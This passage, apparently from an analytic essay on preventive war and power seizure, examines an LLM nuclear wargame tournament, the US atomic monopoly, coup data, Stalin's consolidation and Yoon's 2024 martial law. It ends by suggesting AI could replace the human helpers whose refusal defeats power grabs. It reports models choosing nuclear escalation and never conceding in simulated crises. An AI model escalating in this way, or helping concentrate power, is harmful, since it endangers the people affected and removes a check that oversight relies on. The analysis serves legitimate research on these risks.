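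The 25 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. If opponents de-escalated even less often after conventional attacks, nuclear threats would have had some deterrent effect. Opponents that did not de-escalate may have stayed at the same level rather than escalated. The 268 actions came from only 21 games, so a few long exchanges could have influenced the total considerably.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action the models took was returning all forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of actions. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they may predict that any concession would ruin their reputation.

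The scoring rules offer a simpler explanation. A model that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and the two could not end the game by agreement. Models therefore gained nothing by conceding, unlike in Fearon's bargaining model. The rules also gave strategic threats their full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded models for using one. The models did not know the exact values, but they could see how each turn had changed the territory and learn from it.

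The tournament does support the point that a threat works only if the rival believes it. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had 57 per cent of the two sides' combined nuclear power and still lost every match against the other models. Its opponents judged in their analyses that it was unlikely to use its weapons, and they escalated. A holder known for restraint may therefore be unable to gain as much by threat as the bargaining models predict. It would have to accept less or prove that it was willing to strike.

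### Shifting power and assigned roles

In some scenarios, a rising power faced a declining one. Payne found preventive reasoning in all of these games, with models arguing that they had to act before the balance of power shifted. Claude, playing the declining power, repeatedly argued that showing weakness would invite challenges around the world. Its argument is closer to the fear Fearon described, of having to accept worse terms later, than to the fear of being attacked later.

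But the declining power's instructions had already stated that backing down would set off challenges everywhere. Claude once defended an escalation by arguing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". This reasoning shows that a model can apply the preventive argument when given the premises, but it is weak evidence that the model would arrive at those premises by itself.

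Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and described Alpha's leader as cautious and Beta's as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Each model played both roles and kept a recognisable style of play in both. In one scenario about keeping the trust of allies, a game between Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats, while GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for forty turns and never went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The differences between the models therefore seem real, even if the overall level of violence depends a lot on the instructions and the rules.

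Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people rewarded answers they judged helpful and harmless, but he cannot confirm this without access to the training details. Newer versions have replaced all three models and may play differently.

Each model was also playing the leader of a fictional government with goals someone else had written, so the tournament may not show what it would do in pursuit of its own goals. In one scenario, the models were told that the first to strike would probably survive and dominate, but the rules did not let either side disarm the other. Even an all-out exchange left both with most of their nuclear forces, so neither had the overwhelming advantage assumed in the old argument.

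## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. It did not attack the Soviet Union or use the threat of an attack to disarm or rule it. Critics of the old argument cite this case more than any other, and Bostrom used it as an example of a conquest whose drawbacks would have been too great. How much it counts against the argument depends partly on what an attack could have achieved.

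### Bombs, aircraft and targets

The official yearly totals in the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* are lower than those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* for the same years.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Both series show a small stock before 1948 and rapid growth afterwards. Even the lower one may overstate how many bombs the United States could have used at short notice. Early in 1947 the country probably had parts for only seven bombs, none fully assembled. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces had asked for at least 123 bombs, a number the official stock did not reach until 1949.

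Few Americans knew any of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control. He said only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

Aircraft were also scarce. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that in 1947 the Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out an attack, had only 22 B-29 bombers able to carry atomic bombs. The B-29 lacked the range for some Soviet targets, and Air Force leaders privately accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions. The bombers therefore needed bases near the Soviet Union. *The Foundations of a New World Order*, a chapter on American policy after 1945, reports that by November 1945 the military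 chiefs had listed 35 overseas bases as "essential" or "required". But an Air Force general said there would not be enough planes to use all the bases in one early plan.

Crews would also have had trouble finding their targets. By 1947 planners had listed about 4,000 industrial targets in the Soviet Union, but much of their information was out of date, and they had no agents in the country before 1949. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, doubted in 1948 that unescorted bombers could get through Soviet defences and hit targets "whose locations are not accurately known". The Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, but Battle thinks Denfeld was roughly right.

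American war planners assumed a larger atomic stockpile than the country had. Pincher, from 1946, gave priority to 17 cities that produced two-thirds of Soviet oil. Broiler, from 1947, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow, and repeating the attack if necessary. Broiler's planners expected to have at least 100 bombs, but by June 1948 the country had barely 50.

In May 1949 a committee of senior officers estimated the effects of a larger planned attack on 70 target areas over about 30 days (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target, since a separate study was examining the chances of delivery. On that assumption, it estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill as many as 2.7 million people, about a tenth of the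 population of the target cities.

The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet government surrender or lose control of the country. It expected most Soviet citizens to resent the United States more and be more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although fuel shortages would gradually weaken it. The committee still saw the bomb as a way to start a long war in a stronger position, and it favoured using the bomb early in any war because nothing else could damage the Soviet war effort so quickly.

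The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs for a first strike to destroy. To stop it from becoming a nuclear rival, the United States would have had to wreck the plants that were building the bomb or force the Soviet government to accept inspections. Planners could not locate many ordinary factories, so they were unlikely to find all the secret ones, and the committee did not expect a surrender. So even if the chance of doing terrible damage was high by 1949, the chance of removing the rival, p in the decision rule, was much lower.

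### When officials expected the monopoly to end

Powell's model predicts an attack when a large advantage is about to disappear. The American monopoly was bound to end, but officials disagreed about when. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts, including several by General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime programme to build the bomb.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When the Soviet Union would have the bomb |
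|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 1952 to 1955, with a normal peacetime effort |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | about 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 1960 to 1965, if it worked in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | about 1951 |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
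| September 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

All of these dates were too late. Groves knew more secrets than anyone else on the list and made the worst forecast. He knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles but did not allow for Stalin's ability to force a ruined economy to overcome them. Many others kept predicting "five years" as time passed, so their expected date got later and later.

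A holder that expects several more years of monopoly may do better to wait even if it intends to attack, because its stock of bombs is growing. With W = 100, L = 200 and c = 10, as before, a strike with an 80 per cent chance of success this year and a 90 per cent chance next year would be worth 30 now and 60 next year. If a Soviet bomb would rule out an attack and leave the holder with a peace worth 10, waiting is better as long as the chance of one within the year is below 60 per cent.

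By official figures, the American stock of atomic bombs more than tripled between 1948 and 1949, and in September 1948 the CIA saw almost no chance of a Soviet bomb within a year. A government that expected this and planned a preventive war would have waited for more bombs, and the Soviet test in August 1949 would have surprised it. The lack of an attack before then is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it seems.

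Soviet leaders had reasons to mislead the Americans about their progress. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to be a secret. Gordin argues that such claims could deter an American attack while the Soviet Union still had no bomb. After its first atomic test, the Soviet Union had reason to keep quiet, because the news might provoke an attack before it had built up a stockpile. But the Americans detected the test, and Truman announced it within a month.

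### Calls for war and for an ultimatum

Groves made the preventive argument in a memorandum of January 1946. He wrote that if the United States were "ruthlessly realistic", it would let no foreign power have atomic weapons unless that power was a firm and fully trusted ally, and if any other country began to make them, it would destroy that country's capacity to do so before it became a threat. But he had recently told the Senate that a Soviet bomb was probably fifteen to twenty years away, so by his own estimate there was no hurry.

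The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, expected the Soviet Union to build a nuclear arsenal and thought war would then be inevitable, so he favoured attacking first. His best-known remark on the subject, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?", appeared in *Life* magazine after his death in 1957. Writers usually date it to 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

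This advice depends on von Neumann's forecast of war, though his reputation can make it look like a result of game theory. In the earlier example, an actor certain of suffering a later strike would put V at −120, and almost any attack would then look better than waiting. An actor that thought the strike unlikely might well refrain. The Cold War ended without the war von Neumann predicted, but a single outcome is little evidence of how likely that war was.

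The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, proposed something closer to an ultimatum. In October 1945 he suggested that the United States form a confederation of states and press the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet Union still refused after time to consider, he thought war would be justified. In a talk at Westminster School in November 1948, he discussed several options, including a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Newspapers reported that he had called for such a war. He replied in a letter to *The Times* that he had not urged immediate war, and had said only that the democracies should be ready to use force and make this clear to the Soviet Union.

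Bertrand Russell later gave conflicting accounts of whether he had supported preventive war. In 1953 he called the claim a Communist invention. In a 1959 BBC interview he agreed that he had advocated such a war and said he did not repent. He said he had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and had expected it to give way, but that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". The philosophers Ray Perkins and Douglas Lackey have disagreed about whether such a conditional threat amounts to advocating preventive war.

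A private letter Russell wrote in May 1948 makes the milder interpretation harder to accept. In it he said he did not think the Russians would yield without war, though he hoped he was wrong. He also thought a war would be worthwhile even if the Soviet army overran Western Europe. He seems to have believed then that the West should offer terms first but fight if the Soviet Union refused them, as he expected it would.

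The best-known calls for preventive war from within the government came after the Soviet test. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in an August 1950 speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his remarks. Soon afterwards the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after a newspaper quoted him as saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered. Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators" in a broadcast that September.

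### What official policy said

During the monopoly, the government did not even decide in advance whether it would use the bomb if war came. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, a September 1948 paper known as NSC-30, left that choice to the president and advised the armed forces to plan for atomic war in the meantime. The paper discussed a war that might come but did not consider starting one. It warned that a public debate would raise a moral question too early, and that any sign of hesitation might encourage a Soviet attack, since the bomb was the main counterweight to Soviet power in Europe.

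George Allen, a State Department official, agreed with the paper. But in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* (Allen, 1948), he predicted that public opinion might force the president to use atomic weapons, because Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could prevent.

The government did consider preventive war in *NSC 68*, the National Security Council policy review that went to Truman in April 1950. The United States had more bombs by then, but *NSC 68* still expressed doubt that destroying every planned target would make the Soviet Union ask for terms or keep its army out of Western Europe. It added that the country could go to war only in response to aggression so clear that the overwhelming majority of Americans would accept the use of force. *NSC 68* examined war as one of four courses and recommended a rapid build-up of Western strength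 instead. The prediction about American and foreign opinion that Schwartz quoted comes from its discussion of war.

NSC 68 warned that the Kremlin might be tempted to strike quickly and secretly once it calculated that a surprise attack could cancel American superiority. It concluded that two large arsenals might therefore encourage war instead of deterring it, a danger Schelling later analysed. NSC 68 estimated that the Soviet Union would be able to seriously damage the United States by 1954.

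The bargaining models suggest that a much stronger side can often get what it wants by threatening force, so a full account must explain why the United States issued no ultimatum as well as why it didn't attack. American leaders made informal threats at most. Battle reports that in September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes told Molotov he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets did not stop stalling. But the National Security Council acknowledged in 1950 that the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into agreements.

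One reason may be the size of the most important demand. NSC 68 argued that reliable control of atomic energy required international ownership of dangerous facilities and unlimited access for inspectors to all parts of the Soviet Union, and that the Soviet system could not survive such openness in its existing form. A demand to disarm was therefore close to a demand that Stalin give up his system of rule, and he might have preferred to fight. The United States had offered to give up its own bombs under such controls, but neither side trusted the other to keep its promises, so the offer faced the commitment problem too.

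### Weighing the explanations

The shortage of bombs and aircraft is a good explanation for American restraint in 1946 and 1947, when the country could not have carried out its own plans. The explanation is weaker by 1949, and the shortage was partly the government's own choice. The armed forces shrank from more than 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. In 1948 the services asked for $29 billion, but Truman held them to about $15 billion, partly because he feared that rearmament would provoke the Soviet Union. A government that wanted the option of a preventive war would probably have built more bombers and cut its forces less, so the shortage may itself have been partly a result of restraint.

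Soviet armies were a more lasting obstacle. By 1948, according to Battle, the Soviet Union had 175 divisions and its Eastern European allies had 75, while the United States and Western Europe had fewer than 20 combined. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued that Western estimates greatly exaggerated the Soviet army's strength, but American leaders had to act on the estimates they had. They expected to lose most of Europe at the start of a war. In 1948 the military chiefs advised that going to war over Berlin would be neither prudent nor sound.

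The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate without atomic bombs, by invading America's allies. Soviet troops might have occupied Paris even in a war that the United States eventually won, so the decision rule counts this damage in c rather than L. More bombs would have raised p, but they would not have reduced this damage much unless they could also stop an advancing army.

The burden of occupation is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is less direct. To stop the Soviet Union from trying again to build a bomb, the United States would have had to control or inspect a vast country after defeating it. In the late 1940s it had only two divisions in West Germany, spread out to administer the occupation there. The Harmon committee warned that atomic destruction would complicate postwar problems. But an actor that wanted only to delay a Soviet bomb could have bombed again whenever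 the Soviets rebuilt their plants, without occupying the country.

Moral objections clearly did not extend to every use of the bomb. The United States had used it on two Japanese cities in 1945, and Henry Stimson, the war secretary, later recalled that no responsible official had ever suggested to him that it should not be used in the war. Most Americans approved, and Allen expected the public to demand its use in another war. There is therefore little sign of a strong nuclear taboo in these years. NSC 68 and Truman's broadcast objected to starting a war without provocation, whatever the weapon.

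Democratic leaders also had practical reasons to respect that objection, since they needed public support and allied bases for a long war. It is hard to tell how much of their restraint came from principle rather than this dependence. An attack that ended in a day would have required much less support from the public and allies.

Misjudged timing may explain why the United States did not rush to attack before August 1949, but not why it did not attack soon afterwards. In 1950 it had about 300 bombs, while the Soviet Union had tested its first only the year before and could not yet seriously damage American cities. American officials now knew that their advantage was shrinking, and they still rejected preventive war. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that this shrinking advantage made interest in preventive war much more common in the American government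 and armed forces between 1949 and 1954 than people had assumed, extending well beyond Matthews and Anderson.

Peace was also fairly comfortable for the United States. Its economy was about three times the size of the Soviet Union's, which the war had devastated, and *The Foundations of a New World Order* treats the United States as a rising power that could be patient. *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly* (Freedman and Michaels, 2019) describes how the bomb let the country avoid hard choices about defence, since it seemed to offer a way to punish any aggressor without a large army. The monopoly therefore raised p by making an attack more likely to succeed, but it also raised V by making peace safer and cheaper.

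Historians and political scientists disagree about which of these reasons mattered most. George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) considers several possible explanations for why the United States did not use its lead to stop a Soviet bomb. Scott Silverstone's *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) gives more weight to a norm against preventive war, which he thinks restrained American leaders in the early Cold War. Trachtenberg's evidence makes it harder to claim that preventive war was unthinkable, but a norm can restrain a government even when many of its officials want to break it. The documents support both the practical and the moral reasons, and because both favored restraint, the documents cannot show whether either would have been enough alone.

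### How states without the bomb resist those that have it

In 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union still blocked the land routes to West Berlin, which American, British and French forces occupied. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air for almost a year. The American government also sent two squadrons of B-29s to Britain and described them as able to carry atomic bombs, but these planes were not equipped to do so. The blockade continued until May 1949.

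Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, asks why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. Using a standard list of conflicts, he counts sixteen wars from 1945 to 2010 between a state with nuclear weapons and one without, and nineteen between states without them. China fought American troops in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Iraq defied American threats in 1990.

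A nuclear monopoly may still matter despite these counts. Pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons are far less common than pairs in which neither does, so sixteen wars among them is a high rate. But most nuclear states are large powers with wide interests, and might have fought often even without the bomb. Other researchers whom Avey cites find that nuclear states usually do well in crises with non-nuclear opponents, which suggests that the weapons help their owners even if they do not prevent all resistance.

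Avey argues that the weaker side tries to ensure that a nuclear attack would do the attacker more harm than good. A strike may destroy what the attacker wants, harm its friends, bring in new enemies or encourage other states to build the bomb. The weaker side can add to these drawbacks, for example by seeking help from other countries that might restrain the attacker. It can also reduce the benefit of a strike by not threatening the nuclear state's territory, its most important forces or its government's survival.

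Avey's argument implies that a state with strong conventional forces has to be especially careful, because its nuclear rival might launch a nuclear strike to remove the threat it poses. A weak state can fight more freely, since the nuclear state can deal with it using conventional forces. Avey therefore expects wars under a nuclear monopoly to occur mostly when the nuclear state is also far stronger in conventional forces. The Berlin blockade fits his account of a strong but cautious rival, since the Soviet Union put pressure on the city without seizing it or shooting down the aircraft that supplied it.

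The theory is about how rivals behave during a dispute, while the old argument is about what they may become later. The Soviet Union's caution gave the United States little reason to strike over Berlin, but the Soviets were still building a bomb. Caution can protect a rival from a preventive attack only if the stronger side expects the rival to keep behaving as it does now, or if attacking would harm the stronger side anyway.

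### How close the case came to certain victory

Between 1945 and 1949, American leaders could never count on removing the Soviet Union as a rival. They did not know how many bombers would get through or where all the important targets were, and their officers expected even a perfect attack to begin a long war. They also expected to lose much of Europe, at least for a time. Because p was doubtful and c was high, even an actor with no scruples would hold back under the decision rule. The case is therefore good evidence that a large advantage does not always lead to preventive war, but it does not contradict a claim about actors who are certain to win.

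A better test would need a state that could disarm its rival quickly, with little damage and no effective retaliation, like the nation in Bostrom's example of a disarming button. Truman's statement and NSC 68 suggest that some American leaders would have objected even then, at least to an attack that killed many people. It is less clear that they would have refused to disarm the Soviet Union without bloodshed, since they wanted international control of its atomic programme and had failed to get it by negotiation. They rejected preventive war on principle, but they also expected it to go badly, so they never had to give up an easy victory for that principle.

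## Coups and power struggles inside governments

American leaders never had to decide whether to take an easy victory over the Soviet Union, but many politicians and officers have tried to take all power inside their own countries. The best statistics on such attempts concern coups. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the chief executive. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. (This is Jonathan Powell, not the author of the bargaining models.)

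### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, and 227 succeeded. Later counts are similar. The working paper *coups and regimes* gives 491 attempts and 245 successes. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* put the total since 1950 at more than 490. Powell and Thyne have since provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they expect to make substantial revisions soon.

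The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses a broader definition that can include rebels. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Excluding the conspiracies, 54 per cent of attempts succeeded.

Many people try to seize power when they are far from certain to win, even though they may die or go to prison if they fail. With W = 100, L = 200 and c = 10, as in the earlier examples, a coup with an even chance of success is worth −60. A plotter with these values would go ahead only if he expected doing nothing to be even worse, for example because he thought the ruler would arrest him. Otherwise, he must value power much more highly or overestimate his chances.

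Coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by middle-ranking or junior officers, according to a review of Singh's book in War on the Rocks, because generals have more influence and better connections. This fits Singh's view of a coup as a coordination game, since soldiers are more likely to expect a general to win. Older global datasets contained little information about the plotters, which is one reason Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced a new dataset, Colpus, in *Varieties of Coups D'état*. It records the plotters' identity, goals and relationship to the regime.

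Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri led a failed coup in Benin in December 2025. According to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, written by a scholar who maintains Colpus, about a dozen plotters captured the national television station, broadcast from it and took the two most senior army officers hostage. By Singh's account, the broadcast should have helped them. But although the plotters had surprised their own commanders, they could not stop neighbouring states from intervening. Nigeria sent fighter jets and a regional organisation sent troops, which showed anyone still undecided that the government would probably win.

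### Plots that never become attempts

All these figures have a selection problem, because people who expect to fail usually do not try. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and governments invent plots to justify repression. They rejected 167 alleged coups in which nobody had openly tried to take power. The Cline Center counts conspiracies, but only those that somebody discovered or made up. No dataset includes an officer who considers a coup, decides it would fail and tells nobody.

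The success rate among attempts is therefore a poor guide to how a typical plot would turn out. Suppose possible plots have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 70 per cent, and plotters act only if their chance is above 30 per cent. Half of the attempts will then succeed, although the average plot would have had only a 35 per cent chance.

Selection may also explain why coups have become rarer without becoming much less successful. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports about a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, roughly half of them successful, and four or five a year since 2010. If governments become harder to overthrow, fewer plotters see a good opportunity, but those who go ahead may have about the same odds as before. Powell and Thyne noted that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. This is only weak evidence that coups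 were becoming easier, since 18 attempts with even odds would produce at least 12 successes about 12 per cent of the time.

To test the old argument properly, researchers would need to know how many people could have seized power at little risk but chose not to. *Coups and regimes* reports that attempts occur in about 4 per cent of country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). Nobody knows how often a coup would have succeeded in the other 96 per cent.

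### How rulers fall

A dictator who is overthrown is much more likely to fall to insiders than to a popular uprising or a foreign army. Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out dictators who died naturally in office or left under their own country's rules, so coups account for a smaller share of all dictators' exits.

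Winning a coup does not make the new ruler safe. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* compares leaders who came to power in coups with sitting leaders who illegally extended their power, which is called a self-coup. The leaders who came to power in coups had significantly shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal. Self-coups may not be safer in themselves, because a leader who attempts one already controls the government and may have chosen a moment when his position was strong. Niger's military rulers, who took power in a coup in 2023, faced a coup attempt in August 2026. Janes reports that most soldiers there earned less than $170 a month and that the security forces had lost an average of 33 people a month since the rulers took power.

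Powell and Thyne excluded 52 self-coups, in which the chief executive himself seized more power. Their success rate therefore does not apply to the two cases below, in which Stalin outmanoeuvred colleagues with whom he shared the leadership and South Korea's president tried to take power from the legislature.

### Stalin's changing partners, 1924 to 1930

When Lenin died in 1924, seven men formally shared the leadership of the Soviet Union in the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee. By the end of 1930 only Stalin was left. Polborn and Polborn use this history to introduce their model.

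| Years | Stalin's partners | Target | What the others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–25 | Zinoviev and Kamenev | Trotsky | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky did not defend Trotsky |
| 1925–26 | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky | Zinoviev and Kamenev | Trotsky stood aside |
| 1926–29 | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky | Trotsky | Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Trotsky, but had already lost |
| 1929–30 | Newer members of the leadership | Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky | None of the original seven could help them |

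Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Stalin because Trotsky seemed the most likely to succeed Lenin. In notes dictated before his death, Lenin warned that Stalin had gathered enormous power as the party's general secretary and recommended removing him from that post. Senior party members heard the notes in May 1924, but Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin keep the job, apparently because they thought Trotsky was more dangerous. Polborn and Polborn observe that few people in 1924 would have picked Stalin as the Politburo's most powerful member.

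Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky had more evidence of how Stalin treated his allies, since they joined him just as he was turning on his first partners. But they agreed with him about economic policy and may have believed that this agreement would last.

It is harder to say whether Trotsky made a mistake by standing aside in 1925. Suppose he held 0.2 of the power, Zinoviev and Kamenev together held 0.3, and Stalin's new alliance held 0.5, with each group acting as one player. In Polborn and Polborn's model with α = 2, Trotsky's chance of ending up with all the power is about 18 per cent if he waits to fight the winner, and 15 per cent if he helps the weaker side and then has to fight it. With α = 4, where superior power counts for more, his chance is 4 per cent if he waits and 8 per cent if he helps. Standing aside was therefore reasonable only if the weaker side in any fight had a fair chance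 of winning. Trotsky did ally with Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1926, but by then Stalin had defeated them at a party congress.

Bukharin recognised the danger in 1928 and secretly met Kamenev to complain about Stalin and explore working together against him. Kamenev had lost his Politburo seat and could do little to help. Each of Stalin's rivals looked for allies against him after helping to remove the people best placed to join them.

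These events are hard to reconcile with Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, in which power shifts in a single step or not at all because future victims refuse to help. Stalin needed several steps, and five of his six victims had helped him against an earlier one. Polborn and Polborn's model allows both, but they designed it to reproduce such episodes, so its fit with them is not an independent test of the model.

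Their model also keeps each player's relative power fixed between fights, while Stalin's was growing. As general secretary, he used his influence over appointments to promote supporters, who later helped him outvote Bukharin. This is closer to Svolik's theory, in which a ruler gains power gradually while the others cannot tell how much he has gained.

The Roman leader Octavian followed a similar course. He shared power with Mark Antony and the much weaker Lepidus, removed Lepidus in 36 BC while Antony did nothing, and then defeated Antony. Polborn and Polborn chose both examples because they fit the pattern, so we can't infer from them how often a stronger rival stands aside.

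### South Korea's martial law, December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a televised speech late on 3 December 2024, after a long conflict with the opposition parties that controlled the legislature. Regan, Seo and Bae (2026), in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, report that armed soldiers flew to the National Assembly in helicopters and tried to storm the chamber. Yoon reversed his decision within six hours.

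Yoon had involved very few people beforehand. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the speech. Several later testified that he told them his decision instead of asking for their views. He notified nine other members too late or not at all. According to prosecutors in a related case, Yoon first called only six ministers and added more when the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, suggested a formal meeting. They accused Yoon of lying in court about this, but The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026) reports that he won a final acquittal in November 2026.

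A plotter who tells fewer people is less likely to be exposed. If each person he tells has a 5 per cent chance of warning the opposition, the plot stays secret about 74 per cent of the time when he tells six people and about 36 per cent of the time when he tells twenty. But people who learn of the plan at the last moment have not committed to it, and they have to choose a side when they can already see how others are reacting.

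Under South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the National Assembly demand it. Yoon therefore had to keep at least half of them from voting. He failed because people at several points did not cooperate:

- Citizens and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances and delayed the soldiers.
- Lawmakers forced their way through the cordon of soldiers and police. All 190 who reached the chamber voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party.
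- Many soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The Constitutional Court later named this, along with the citizens' resistance, as a reason why the vote could take place so quickly.
- The cabinet formally lifted martial law after the vote.

Some people did cooperate with Yoon. Defence minister Kim Yong-hyun took responsibility for ordering in the soldiers, and courts later convicted several military and police officials. The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* describes how the Presidential Security Service used barricades to block his arrest in January 2025, even after lawmakers had impeached him. The guards' support protected Yoon for a while but was not enough to let him govern.

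These events support Singh's account of coups. Television showed the soldiers struggling to enter the building, and the unanimous vote then gave every official a public sign that Yoon was losing. His speech accused the opposition of sympathizing with North Korea but did not convince people that he had already won. His failure also shows the limits of rank, since even as commander-in-chief he could not count on the people below him.

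The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had meant to paralyse the National Assembly for a considerable time and had tried to arrest political opponents, including the leader of his own party. Yoon says he only wanted to warn the opposition. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

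In July 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence against former president Yoon for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and resisting arrest. Xinhua's *S. Korean ex-President Yoon faces possible election invalidation after suspended sentence upheld* (2026) also reports a 30-year sentence, imposed that June, over drone flights into North Korea. Prosecutors said Yoon ordered the flights to raise tensions and create an excuse for martial law. His lawyers said the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish. Yoon has appealed the 30-year sentence.

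Courts have also punished his helpers. Kim received 30 years in prison, and four other military and police officials received between 3 and 18 years. A former justice minister received 25 years, which an appeals court reduced in October 2026, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). An appeals court sentenced Han to 15 years, but WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for aiding Yoon, nine to three, and sent the case back. The majority found insufficient proof that he had meant to help Yoon's plan, and noted his testimony that he had tried to talk Yoon out of it.

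Such sentences make joining a future plot more dangerous, but severe punishment does not always deter people. In 1996 a South Korean court sentenced the former dictator Chun Doo-hwan to death for crimes that included seizing power, although he later received a pardon. Yoon went ahead despite this precedent, perhaps because he overestimated his chances or did not think of his plan as a crime.

### A gradual success and an abrupt failure

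Stalin took power from his colleagues gradually. At each step he offered some of them a share in a victory over someone they already opposed, and they had to guess what he would do later. By the time his rivals recognised the danger, they had lost the chance to unite against him. Yoon, by contrast, revealed his aim in one evening and gave almost everyone outside his small circle a reason to resist. South Korean lawmakers recognised the danger immediately and could defeat him with a single vote.

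Speed alone cannot explain the difference, because most coups are abrupt and about half succeed. Stalin also worked in a one-party state without a free press or independent courts, while Yoon faced an elected legislature and live television. Boix and Svolik's argument that institutions help a ruler's partners restrain him fits the South Korean case well. It fits the Soviet case less well. An institution can protect power sharing only if its members use it against the person who threatens them, and although the Politburo and party congresses met regularly, Stalin used their votes to defeat his rivals.

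Both cases also weaken Bostrom's suggestion that the fear of being excluded next will hold a group together. Stalin's partners had good reason to fear being excluded next and helped him anyway. The South Korean lawmakers were already under attack, so they did not need to foresee a later threat.

Stalin needed votes and loyal officials, and Yoon needed soldiers willing to force their way into a crowded building. Neither had a weapon that made other people's cooperation unnecessary. Some researchers expect AI to replace such helpers, and machines that did so would have removed the obstacle that stopped Yoon.

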